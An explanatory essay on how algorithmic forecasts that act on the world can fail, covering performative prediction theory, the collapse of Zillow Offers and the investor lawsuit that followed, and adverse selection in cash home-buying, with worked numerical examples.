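# What business failures of algorithmic forecasting teach about delegating decisions to AI agents

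## What changes when a forecast is allowed to act?

Algorithmic forecasting uses statistical and machine-learning models to estimate quantities that a business does not yet know, such as the resale price of a house or next week's demand for bread. Traditionally, a person read the estimate and then decided what to do. Some companies have instead let software act on the forecasts, making purchases, ordering stock and setting prices without anyone reviewing each case. A few of them lost large sums, and a recurring suspicion is that their forecasts had begun to influence the prices and sales they were estimating. These failures are relevant again because businesses are now handing similar decisions to AI agents, which choose their own actions.

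### Forecast, decision rule and action

A forecast is an estimate of an unknown quantity. It has no effect until a decision rule turns it into a choice and a person or program carries that choice out. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, a newsletter article from the European weather centre ECMWF, Palmer and Richardson (2014) set out the standard rule for deciding whether to take a precaution. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking whenever the forecast probability of the bad event exceeds C/L. For example, if a commuter values the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at $1 and the harm of a soaking at $10, the commuter should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

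The forecast, the rule or the action can fail while the other two work. The weather app may show a 2% chance of rain when the true chance is 60%, so the commuter follows a sensible rule and still gets wet. Or the app may correctly show 30%, but the commuter's rule is to carry an umbrella only above 50%, which is far too high for someone who minds a soaking ten times as much as the nuisance of carrying one. Or the forecast and the rule may both be fine, but the commuter picks up a broken umbrella. One wet morning isn't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether anything went wrong, since rain sometimes follows a good 5% forecast. Telling them apart requires a record of the forecast, the decision and the action over many mornings.

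*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's "quality", its match with what happened, from its "value", the benefit to the people who use it. Value depends on the user as well as the forecast. Palmer and Richardson compared forecasts of heavy rain over Europe in the summer of 2014 and found that ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast had no value for users whose ratio C/L, the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss those precautions would prevent, was very low or very high. Those users would have done better to rely on the long-run frequency of rain. Users in the middle of the range gained from the same forecast. An accuracy figure is therefore little help in deciding whether a company should let a forecast control its spending.

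### Loops, gain, delay and exposure

Many business forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. When a traffic app shows an empty road, drivers take it, and when a video site predicts that a video will be a hit, it displays the video prominently, which helps make it one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the published forecast without jumps, at least one forecast exists that will come true after publication.

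That such a forecast exists does not mean that anyone will arrive at it. When a company acts on a forecast, observes the result and bases the next forecast on what it observed, it has a feedback loop: a cycle in which an action changes the data on which the next action is based. A toy version takes one line:

next price = constant + k × last forecast

In this example, the first forecast is 110, and each later forecast equals the previous price. In both columns below, the constant makes forecast and outcome match only at a price of 100, so the first forecast is 10 too high.

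| Round | Price when k = 0.5 (constant 50) | Price when k = 1.2 (constant −20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.00 | 112.00 |
| 2 | 102.50 | 114.40 |
| 3 | 101.25 | 117.28 |
| 4 | 100.63 | 120.74 |
| 5 | 100.31 | 124.88 |

Each round halves the price's distance from 100 on the left and multiplies it by 1.2 on the right, so the price on the right moves further and further from 100. The number k is the gain of the loop, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks on each pass. Whether the disturbance grows depends on the size of k, not its sign. With k = −1.2, the price would swing above and below 100 by a larger amount each round, which is roughly what happens when a traffic forecast keeps sending everyone to the road that was empty yesterday.

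The table also shows how monitoring accuracy alone can mislead. In the first round the stable loop misses by 5 (a forecast of 110, a price of 105), while the runaway loop misses by 2. When the gain is close to 1, a forecast nearly fulfils itself, so it looks accurate whatever its value. The warning sign is the trend in the errors, which shrink on the left and grow on the right, and it takes several rounds to see.

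Feedback delay is the time between an action and the first evidence of whether it was right. Exposure is the money a company has committed to decisions whose results it does not yet know. Multiplying daily spending by the delay gives the exposure, so a company that commits $1 million a day and waits 90 days for its first results has $90 million at stake by then. If it doubles its daily spending during the wait without any new evidence, because nothing bad has happened yet, its exposure climbs towards $180 million.

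Real loops can have a gain below 1. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured one around the Zestimate, the automated home valuation on the property company Zillow's website. Zillow occasionally changed the algorithm, which moved estimates overnight although the houses had not changed. This let the researchers isolate the effect of the estimate itself. A Zestimate 1% higher raised the seller's listing price by 0.733%. For a given listing price, it raised the eventual sale price by a further 0.081%. Zillow then used listing and sale prices to update its estimates for comparable homes, which closed the loop. Because only part of any change carried through each step, a simulated shock that raised all estimates by an average of 20% died out after about 60 rounds.

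Fu and colleagues also looked for this fading in real prices after the shock of March 2020, when the pandemic pushed prices up in some postcodes and down in others. The gap in listing prices between the two groups reached about 5% that summer and fell to about 2% by the end of the year. This fits the simulation, though the later measurements of the gap are too imprecise to show that it had closed. The study covers three cities over two years, and a feedback loop in which private sellers see a price estimate online. It did not measure the gain of the loop created when a company bids its own cash based on the estimate.

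### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general theory of such loops. It calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In one of its examples, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once that model is in use. In ordinary machine learning the data would be the same whatever the model; here every model has data of its own. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly model θ predicts a data point z. Retraining means fitting a new model to the data that the last one brought about:

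θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced returns the same model, because that model already fits the data best. In the toy loop, the stable forecast is 100.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model, meaning that a change of one unit in θ shifts the data by at most ε units. The smoothness β limits how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the fitted model. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and a sharper curve means the same pull moves the model less. Retraining converges when the world reacts weakly enough to the model, relative to how firmly the data determine the model. The factor εβ/γ is an upper limit on the gain, so after n rounds the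 remaining distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ⁿ times the original distance. For squared error, β equals γ and the condition reduces to ε < 1. One of the paper's counterexamples is the toy loop with a constant of 1, which diverges once ε exceeds 1.

Even when the factor is below 1, errors can take a long time to shrink. An error falls below a hundredth of its original size in 7 rounds if the factor is 0.5, but takes 90 rounds if it is 0.95. The factor also affects how far a company can trust the margins of error around its forecasts, because *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) links it to whether valid uncertainty guarantees are possible.

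A loop with a factor above 1 is not guaranteed to settle, but it will not necessarily run away. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that kept retraining on 18,357 loan records while applicants adjusted features such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A variant that updated the model in small steps settled even at some sensitivities above its theoretical limit. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the factor shrinks in proportion when the model drives only part of the data. If a quarter of the toy forecaster's prices came from a market that its forecasts did not affect, a gain of 1.2 would drop to 0.9 and the loop would settle.

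### What the theory leaves out

The theorem is stated in terms of rounds of retraining and distance between models, and for a business its largest omission is money. Suppose a trader in the toy market buys one unit each round at the forecast price and sells it at the price that follows. With k = 0.5 the loop converges, as the theory predicts, and the trader loses 9.69 over the five rounds. With k = 1.2 the loop diverges and the trader makes 14.88. So convergence doesn't guarantee a profit, and an unstable loop can look like a successful business for as long as somebody keeps paying the higher price. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative regret, which adds up the excess loss of every model deployed along the way. That is closer to what a company cares about, but the loss is still prediction error, which somebody has to translate into dollars.

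A stable model is also not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their numbers, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. A model that forecasts 83% has a lower average squared error, even though heads comes up only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A company that rewards its forecasters only for low error may be partly rewarding steering.

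The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times, so it cannot represent a warehouse that is already full or a neighbourhood where the company already owns forty houses. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the population's response depend on its current state as well as on the model, and found conditions under which retraining still converges. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the theory to cases where some outcomes are missing, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted.

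Business decision rules often use thresholds, such as buying below a set price or reordering below a set stock level. Near a threshold, a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in the outcome, whereas the theorem requires outcomes to change gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses an example from the original paper in which the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at or below one half and 0 when it is above. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no single model is stable. Farina and Perdomo proved that choosing at random among the successive models of a suitable learning algorithm produces a mixture that is stable however the population responds. But stable forecasts can still be inaccurate. Even the best possible forecast in this example, one half, is off by one half every time.

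### How an AI agent differs

The systems discussed so far produce a number and apply a fixed rule to it. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives a similar definition in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* and adds that agents use tools as needed and adapt to changing inputs. The boundary between agents and other AI systems is blurry. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), all the definitions include autonomy, but the field has no standard way to measure it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, therefore treats agency as a combination of properties that a system possesses to a significant degree.

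*Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, makes the most useful distinction for delegated decisions. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance, while in an agent, the language model directs its own steps and use of tools. A forecast joined to a fixed rule is the most rigid kind of workflow. If such a system is meant to keep the commuter dry, it will output "umbrella" or "no umbrella". An agent with the same goal and a credit card might check a second forecast, book a taxi or move the meeting.

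That freedom limits what an outsider can check. An engineer can feed a fixed rule every plausible forecast, list what it would do, and estimate the gain of its loop from past data. An agent may never state a forecast, so there may be nothing to score separately from the decision, and its response to the same price can differ from one day to the next. It can also act at several points in a loop, changing a price, placing an order and writing to a supplier in the same hour. However, an agent can notice that something looks absurd and stop, which a fixed rule such as "estimate minus 3%" cannot do. Schluntz and Zhang warn of "the potential for compounding errors" and recommend extensive testing in closed environments.

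The business record covers three kinds of decision. In home buying, companies including Zillow, through Zillow Offers, paid cash for houses based on automated valuations and learned what the houses were worth only when they resold them. In ordering, each firm in a supply chain forecasts demand from the orders of the firm below it, so small changes in what shoppers buy can become large swings in factory orders. This is called the bullwhip effect. In pricing, sellers' algorithms use one another's prices as inputs, and two of them once drove the price of a book far above what any reader would pay.

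## Why did Zillow lose money buying homes in a rising market?

The US property website Zillow bought, repaired and resold houses through Zillow Offers from 2018 to 2021. It closed the business in November 2021, expecting to lose more than half a billion dollars on houses it had just bought or agreed to buy, even though that year's fast-rising prices should have helped a company that resells houses within months. Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, while investors who sued it blamed managers for raising offers above what the algorithm recommended.

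Much of the detail comes from that lawsuit's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the shareholder Jeremy Jaeger brought as lead plaintiff. It quotes Zillow's financial reports, press articles based on interviews with employees, and five anonymous former employees. The purchase and sales figures are Zillow's own. The employees' accounts are less certain, because the investors' lawyers chose which to use and no trial has tested them.

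### Thin margins and a large target

Zillow Offers opened in April 2018 in Phoenix and Las Vegas. It joined other companies that made fast cash offers for homes, known as iBuyers. The largest, Opendoor, had started in 2014. In February 2019 Zillow's co-founder Rich Barton returned as chief executive. He set a target of 5,000 homes a month and annual revenue of $20 billion within five years, up from total company revenue of $1.3 billion in 2018. By the end of 2019 Zillow was buying in 22 markets. It paused purchases when the pandemic began and resumed them within a few months.

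According to the complaint, an offer usually began with the automated Zestimate. Pricing analysts adjusted it, and other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow then offered the owner the price it expected to resell the house for. If the owner was interested, an inspector visited, and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs. The owner could choose a closing date between 7 and 90 days away, so Zillow committed to a price well before it owned the house, and then still had to renovate and sell it. Barton said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead.

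Zillow expected to earn its money from a fee on each transaction and from services such as title insurance, with little coming from the resale itself. It promised investors to keep its return per home, before interest, within 2 percentage points of breakeven. On a $400,000 house, that allowed anything from a loss of $8,000 to a gain of $8,000. A forecast that was 3% too high was enough to push an otherwise break-even house out of that range.

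The range had an upper limit because a large profit meant Zillow was offering too little. Owners would turn down low offers, and Zillow needed to buy many homes to spread its costs.

### Too much profit and too few houses

The first sign of trouble was that Zillow made more profit per home than it intended. Its return per home was 668 basis points in the last quarter of 2020 and 549 in the first quarter of 2021, around three times the upper limit of its target range, because prices had risen faster between offer and resale than its models predicted. Zillow bought only 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, or about 620 a month.

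In May 2021 the finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors that purchases were "not quite at the pace we planned" and that Zillow was refining its models to catch up with prices. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing an attendee, that a senior vice president called the situation "code red" at an internal meeting that spring. A former data scientist quoted in the complaint said the company had concluded that it was "under-modeling" the rise in house prices, so it was making too much on each home and gaining too little market share.

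That diagnosis was reasonable, but it applied only to past offers. Zillow's home sales in early 2021 showed that its offers from the previous autumn and winter had been too low, but not whether an offer made in June would be too low by the time the house came up for sale in September.

Zillow publicly expressed great confidence in its valuations. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as an initial cash offer, and it soon extended this to about 900,000 homes. The chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that when owners rejected Zillow's offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. This comparison left out every house Zillow bought, and adverse selection, discussed in the next section, is a reason to expect those houses to differ.

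### From record purchases to closure

Zillow's purchases doubled in the second quarter of 2021 and then rose two and a half times in the third.

| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Unsold at end of quarter | Return per home, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 | +549 basis points |
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 | +576 basis points |
| Third | 9,680 | roughly 3,000 | about 9,700 | loss of 500 to 700 basis points expected on unsold homes |

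Zillow sold slightly more homes than it bought in the first quarter, but in the third it bought about three for every one it sold, with third-quarter sales estimated from the change in unsold homes. When Barton announced on 5 August that the company was "back on track" to reach 5,000 homes a month, the latest profit figure, 576 basis points, came from homes sold by the end of June. Zillow can have bought few of those at that summer's highest prices.

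If the last two figures in the table are comparable, Zillow's return per home fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. On a $400,000 house, that would turn a $23,000 gain into a loss of between $20,000 and $28,000.

Outside analysts noticed that Zillow had overpaid for homes before the company announced anything. On 4 October, after studying price cuts on Zillow's listings in Phoenix, the bank RBC warned that the company still held many homes it had "bought at too high a price". On 18 October Zillow said it would sign no new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a renovation backlog. At the end of the month another bank, KeyBanc, reported that Zillow was asking less than it had paid for 66% of its listed homes, by 4.5% on average. In Phoenix the share was 93%.

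On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its jobs. It lowered the recorded value of its unsold homes by $304 million to reflect the resale prices it now expected. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

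The October pause stopped new contracts, but Zillow still had to honour those it had signed, and it bought another 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter. Revenue from homes exceeded $3.3 billion that quarter, up from $304 million a year earlier. Zillow Offers thus had its largest sales after Zillow decided to close it. Bloomberg reported that Zillow was seeking about $2.8 billion for 7,000 homes, an average of $400,000 each. At that average, Zillow's exposure was roughly $7 billion, counting the 9,700 or so unsold homes it held and the 8,200 it was still under contract to buy when it announced the closure.

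### Zillow's explanation

Barton said in the Zillow Group announcement that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". On that day's earnings call, he added that Zillow could not predict prices accurately enough to make buying homes "a safe business to be in". The company also cited shortages of labour and materials, which had slowed renovations, so it held homes for longer while prices moved.

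Some evidence supports this account. Zillow's offers were too low in the winter and too high by late summer. A company that aims to land within 2% of breakeven cannot absorb swings of that size, even if they average out to zero, and buying more homes makes each swing more expensive. Leaving such a business because the forecasts are too volatile would be sensible.

But the write-down shows only that Zillow paid more for the homes than it later expected to receive, not that its forecasts were too high. Zillow did not necessarily pay the prices its models had forecast. The announcement did not mention any additions to those prices.

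### The investors' explanation

Investors allege that Zillow made such additions on a large scale. The Wall Street Journal, which interviewed current and former employees, reported that in the spring of 2021 Zillow planned to buy more homes by paying well above what its algorithm and analysts considered market value. Employees took the plan's name, Project Ketchup, as a pun on catching up with Opendoor.

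The tool was an overlay, a fixed addition to an algorithm's output, applied to many decisions at once. The Journal described several automatic add-ons, including a "gross pricing overlay" that could by itself add up to 7%. Pricing analysts found that the system routinely overrode their decisions. The former data scientist said that a first overlay of about 4% arrived in late May or early June, and that by July the overlays combined had raised offers across the country by an average of 7% to 8%.

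A former pricing analyst said that, from about March 2021, the system began adding amounts to offers in the pricing spreadsheet, and the analyst could not change them. The additions were around $10,000 at first and later reached $100,000. In one case, the analyst priced a house at $800,000 and the system added $75,000. At first about one offer in ten received an addition, and by September nine in ten did. Colleagues complained on the company's messaging system, but the machine-learning team insisted that the additions were correct. When the data scientist asked a superior about overpaying, the superior replied that Zillow now had a greater appetite for risk.

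Zillow does not seem to dispute that overlays existed. In *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), an appeal before the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit), the company argued that it first disclosed its "manual overlays" on 9 and 17 November 2021. The disagreement is about what the overlays were for and how much harm they did.

The investors' own witnesses disagree about what the overlays were for. The pricing analyst believed they reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, but could not give a specific basis for this. If that is right, the overlay was itself a forecast, added because the first one had proved too low. The data scientist said that the pricing team set the overlays and that Zillow did not change its algorithms. A former renovation manager recalled hearing managers say that Zillow was deliberately overpaying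 to win market share. These accounts could all be partly true, since correcting a forecast that is 5% too low and bidding 5% extra to win more sellers produce the same offer.

Some of the investors' evidence is also weaker than it looks. They attribute the doubling of purchases in the second quarter to the overlays, but if the first large overlay arrived at the end of May, Zillow had priced many of the homes it bought by the end of June without it. Zillow had also launched a new version of the Zestimate in June, and it credited the extra purchases to better models and more automation. The third-quarter jump fits the investors' timing better. The pricing analyst reviewed only homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days, and always concluded that they would have sold at the price without the overlay. The analyst's performance rating depended on the accuracy of those original prices.

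The account of Project Ketchup's end may be the most damaging part. The data scientist said it wound down unofficially around August, once Zillow was on course to meet its annual purchase target, but did not think anyone removed the overlays. The pricing analyst saw additions until November. If both are right, the higher prices continued after the shortage of purchases that had justified them ended.

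### The renovation backlog

Zillow couldn't resell most houses until contractors had worked on them, and in 2021 it gave contractors more houses and less money for each. A former renovation manager in the Southwest said the average budget per house fell from $8,000–$10,000 to about $4,500. Another former employee, who later worked for one of Zillow's contractors, said Zillow cut its rates by around 20%. Smaller budgets improved the profit figures that investors were watching and let Zillow deduct less for renovation from its offers, which made the offers more attractive to sellers.

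Contractors began to refuse Zillow's renovation work. One in Southern California told Business Insider that the rival iBuyer Redfin paid $2.25 a foot for painting while Zillow paid $1.35. A former manager said that one southeastern market normally had about 300 homes at some stage of renovation, but about 700 were waiting by June and 1,000 by September.

Zillow attributed the backlog to a shortage of workers and supplies across the economy, while several employees said the company had caused it. Both could have contributed, though the shortage does not explain why contractors preferred Zillow's competitors.

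Holding an unsold house cost Zillow $208 a day, according to the complaint's average of three estimates, or about $2 million a day for 9,700 houses. At that rate, an extra month of holding a $400,000 house cost about 1.6% of its price, which is most of the 2% that Zillow allowed itself to lose.

The backlog also delayed evidence of whether Zillow was overpaying, because a house waiting for a painter has no sale price. As purchases accelerated, the results were unknown for a growing share of homes, and the reported profits came from homes bought earlier, for less. Zillow Group said that limited resale capacity had pushed some closings from the third quarter into the fourth. Zillow didn't pause buying until mid-October, although the same former manager in the Southwest recalled Barton mentioning on a call in July or August that it might slow or stop buying to clear the backlog.

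### How much each explanation can account for

According to the published numbers, homes sold in the second quarter returned about 5.8%. If Zillow had paid 7% to 8% more for similar homes and nothing else had changed, it would have lost roughly 1.2% to 2.2%. That is close to the lower limit Zillow had set itself, and far too small a loss to justify shutting the business.

Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on its unsold homes. The remaining 3 to 6 percentage points must have come from elsewhere, such as slower price growth, the cost of waiting for renovations, or a worse mix of houses. Slower price growth would support Zillow's explanation, but the cost of waiting counts partly against it if the employees are right about what caused the delays.

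So the overlays can account for more than half of the swing but probably not all of it. They also left Zillow more exposed to whatever caused the rest. With a 5.8% cushion, an unexpected cost of 4% per home would have left Zillow with a small profit, but after the overlays the same cost produced a serious loss on several times as many homes. This calculation depends heavily on one former employee's memory of the overlays. It also assumes the underlying forecasts stayed as cautious as they had been in the spring, which is doubtful because Zillow was revising its models at the same time.

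Neither explanation depends on Zillow's purchases having raised the prices that its models then learned from. This could happen in a neighbourhood where one company buys many houses, but Barton described Zillow's share of the overall market as a matter of "basis points". The documented feedback loop came from Zillow's own decisions. High profits led managers to raise offers, which brought in more homes, and these took so long to sell that profits stayed high while losses built up.

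### Jaeger v. Zillow

The lawsuit is about whether Zillow misled shareholders, so it only indirectly addresses why the homes lost money. In August 2021 Zillow attributed its record purchases partly to "the progress we have made in strengthening our pricing models". Investors say this was misleading because the overlays were the real cause of the purchases. According to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026), Zillow replies that it had claimed only progress, not accuracy, and that press and analyst reports had already described its forecasting problems seven times without affecting the share price.

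Investors first sued in November 2021, two weeks after the closure. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in December 2022, according to the timeline in Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. In August 2024, the court allowed Jaeger to represent everyone who had bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision on 26 September 2025, finding that the November announcement had revealed enough new information about Zillow's pricing problems to match the earlier statements about progress. It ruled only on whether the case could proceed as a class action, not on whether the overlays caused the losses. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on 5 October 2026 (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026).

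Zillow agreed on 28 October 2026 to settle the investors' class action for $212.5 million in cash, as Stempel reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (2026). The trial had been due to begin on 13 September 2027, and it will not take place if the court approves the agreement. Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, believes this is the largest securities settlement in the history of that federal district.

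The court papers give different counts of the homes for which Zillow overpaid. The complaint puts the number at more than 9,700, with about as many purchases still to close. The judge's 2024 order, which summarises the investors' allegations, says Zillow admitted overpaying for "nearly 18,000 homes". The counts differ mostly because the larger one includes homes under contract. An analyst's note in the complaint lists 9,700 homes already bought and 8,200 under contract, or 17,900 in total. Zillow eventually bought slightly more than 8,200 homes in the fourth quarter, fewer than the roughly 9,700 that the complaint's description implies.

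Neither total is a count of individual mistakes. Zillow announced its losses in dollars and did not say how many homes they covered. When KeyBanc compared asking prices with purchase prices, a third of the listed homes were priced at or above what Zillow had paid. The safest reading is that Zillow expected to lose money on the two groups of homes combined.

### What failed, and what evidence could show it

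If Zillow's explanation is right, the forecast failed. The company followed its rule of offering roughly the expected resale price, but its estimates were not good enough. A more accurate model or a wider margin for error might have saved the business, though sellers would have disliked the lower offers that a wider margin required.

If the investors are right, the decision rule failed, because managers who needed more houses set aside both the forecast and the team that checked it. A better forecast would not have helped much, since managers would have applied the overlay to it too. Zillow would then be a better example of an override, a change that people make to an algorithm's recommendation, than of an algorithm left to run by itself. Overrides can also improve on an algorithm, and a later section covers when they do.

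The pricing analyst believed that the machine-learning team's forecasts set the overlays. If so, Zillow used one model to correct another, over the objections of its human analysts. The losses would again stem from the forecast, but also from the decision to give the analysts no way to block the overlays.

The most useful evidence would be a record, for each house, of the model's original forecast, the analyst's price, the overlay, the final offer and the eventual sale price. If the original forecasts for homes that Zillow agreed to buy in July and August were close to the sale prices, the overlays caused the losses. If those forecasts were themselves several percent too high, Zillow's explanation would be much more plausible. Zillow could also compare offers with and without an overlay, since the pricing analyst's figures suggest that about half of all summer offers had none, but it would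 have to allow for differences between the two groups of houses.

Internal messages could show how Zillow chose the size of the overlays. It would support the view that they were a correction if Zillow based them on expected price growth, and the investors' account if Zillow based them on how many more homes it needed to buy to meet its annual target. Renovation records could separate the losses caused by delays from those caused by prices. Zillow and the investors' lawyers may already have much of this material, but the settlement makes it less likely that anyone else will see it.

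## Why can a price estimate that is right on average still lead to overpaying?

A company that makes cash offers for houses buys only those whose owners accept. Sellers usually know more about their houses than the company does, and they are more likely to accept when its valuation model has estimated too high a price. So even if the model's errors average zero across all the houses it values, its estimates will be too high on average for the houses the company buys. This is called adverse selection, where better-informed people accept mainly the offers that are bad for whoever makes them. It affects anyone who makes offers to people who know more, including the AI shopkeepers discussed in a later section, whose customers talk them into bad deals.

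A related problem, the winner's curse, can make unbiased bidders overpay even when the seller has no inside knowledge. Suppose four iBuyers value the same house, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of $15,000, meaning that about two-thirds of estimates land within $15,000 of the truth. The owner doesn't know what the house is worth and sells to the highest bidder, who has probably overestimated its value. On average, the highest of the four estimates is about $15,400 too high, compared with about $8,500 when there are two bidders.

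### A worked example

Now suppose a single buyer's valuation errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $15,000. The buyer offers $10,000 less than its estimate to leave a margin. Sellers know the true value, but a quick sale is worth $10,000 to them, so they accept any offer no more than $10,000 below the true value.

The buyer offers the true value, plus the error in its estimate, minus $10,000. The seller will take any price at or above the true value minus $10,000, and so accepts whenever the error is zero or positive, which happens half the time. The positive half of a bell curve averages 0.798 standard deviations, so the estimates for the houses the buyer gets are too high by an average of 0.798 × $15,000, or about $12,000. After subtracting the $10,000 margin, the buyer overpays by about $2,000 on average. If sellers had accepted at random, the buyer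 would have paid an average of $10,000 less than the houses were worth.

Suppose managers want more houses and add $12,000 to every offer, much as Zillow's overlays did. The offer is now the true value, plus the error, plus $2,000. Sellers accept unless the error is below −$12,000, which is 0.8 standard deviations under the mean, so about 79% accept. The average error among them is the height of the standard bell curve at 0.8 divided by the share who accept, times the standard deviation:

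0.2897 / 0.7881 × $15,000 ≈ $5,500

Adding the $2,000 gives an average overpayment of about $7,500. The table includes a more cautious offer for comparison.

| Offer | Sellers who accept | Average error in the estimate, houses bought | Average overpayment | Loss per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate − $16,000 | 34% | +$16,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Estimate − $10,000 | 50% | +$12,000 | $2,000 | $98,000 |
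| Estimate + $2,000 | 79% | +$5,500 | $7,500 | $592,000 |

The extra $12,000 multiplies the total loss by six, but some plausible checks would not reveal this. The estimates for purchased houses look more accurate than before, because the higher offers attract sellers whose houses the model had undervalued. These additional houses also cost about $3,700 less than they are worth on average. The loss grows because the half of sellers who would have sold anyway now receive $12,000 more.

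The acceptance rate gives a better warning, and it is available within days, while resale prices take months. It would also rise from 50% to 79% if there were no overlay and the model had drifted $12,000 too high. An unexplained jump in acceptances is a reason to check whether offers have become too generous, although sellers may instead be in more of a hurry or a rival may have stopped bidding. But a company trying to buy more houses will be tempted to treat the jump as good news.

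Rejected offers should usually look low. In the example with a $10,000 margin, they are about $22,000 below the true value. Yet Zillow was confident in its valuations because its rejected offers came within 1% of the eventual sale prices. If those offers were about right, its accepted ones were probably somewhat too high, although rising prices would have hidden this for a while. This is only suggestive, because owners also turn down offers for reasons unrelated to price.

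A buyer can protect itself by offering less, as in the table's first row, but it then buys far fewer houses. It can also improve its estimates. With the $10,000 margin, it breaks even once the standard deviation of its errors falls to about $12,500. *iBuyer vs Agent*, a working paper on ways of selling homes, suggests a third remedy, which is to base part of the seller's payment on the eventual resale price. Suppose the buyer in the example based half of its price on its estimate and half on the resale price, still minus $10,000. Half of sellers would accept, as before, but the buyer would pay an average of $4,000 too little instead of $2,000 too much. This assumes that sellers don't mind waiting for part of their money, but many people who sell to an iBuyer are in a hurry.

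### Evidence from iBuyers' purchases

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) looked for adverse selection in property records from 2013 to 2018. The records covered Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County near Atlanta. iBuyers made more than 6,000 purchases and sales in these markets.

The iBuyers did not overpay on average. They resold houses for about 5% more than they had paid. Most of this gross spread came from buying at a discount. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar houses in the same postcode and quarter, which is about $9,000 on an average house. They then sold for about 1.6% more than other sellers. Hidden faults are unlikely to explain the discount, because a fault such as noisy neighbours would usually still be there a few months later, when the houses resold at a premium.

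The 5% is not profit, because it excludes both the fees that iBuyers charged sellers and the costs of staff, borrowing, repairs and property taxes. It is a small margin for a company that owns houses for months at a time. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the co-authors, told The Real Deal, a property news site, that a 5% fall in house prices would erode it.

To see how iBuyers set their prices, Buchak and colleagues fitted a hedonic model, which predicts a house's price from recorded features such as its size, age and location. These features and local price trends explained over 80% of the variation in prices in sales involving an iBuyer and 68% in other sales. The researchers infer that ordinary buyers also respond to things that are hard to record, such as the view or a neighbour's neglected house. Sellers can see these things too, which gives them an advantage over a buyer relying on an algorithm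 that lacks this information. Part of the gap may instead arise because iBuyers preferred standard houses, whose prices are easier to explain whoever buys them.

That preference is evidence that they worried about adverse selection. Using sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers were active in these markets, the researchers worked out which kinds of house a hedonic model prices badly. iBuyers later bought none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price, even in cities where they were active. Among the houses they bought, they earned least on those that were harder to price. They also avoided houses that had less than a 20% chance of selling within three months.

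### How much better pricing would help

Buchak and colleagues then built a model of a housing market to estimate how large the business could become. In the model, only some sellers are in a hurry, and an iBuyer sees only a noisy signal of whether a house needs repairs. They adjusted the model to match the 2018 data, in which iBuyers had about 5% of sales.

An iBuyer needed both speed and accuracy. One that took 90 days to close instead of 15 had almost no customers, and one that could not tell good houses from bad kept just over 1% of sales. Even perfect technology would raise the share to only 20%, partly because an iBuyer's houses sit empty until they sell, whereas most owners keep living in theirs. Letting the iBuyer rent out its houses in the meantime raised its share to about 14%, nearly three times the starting point.

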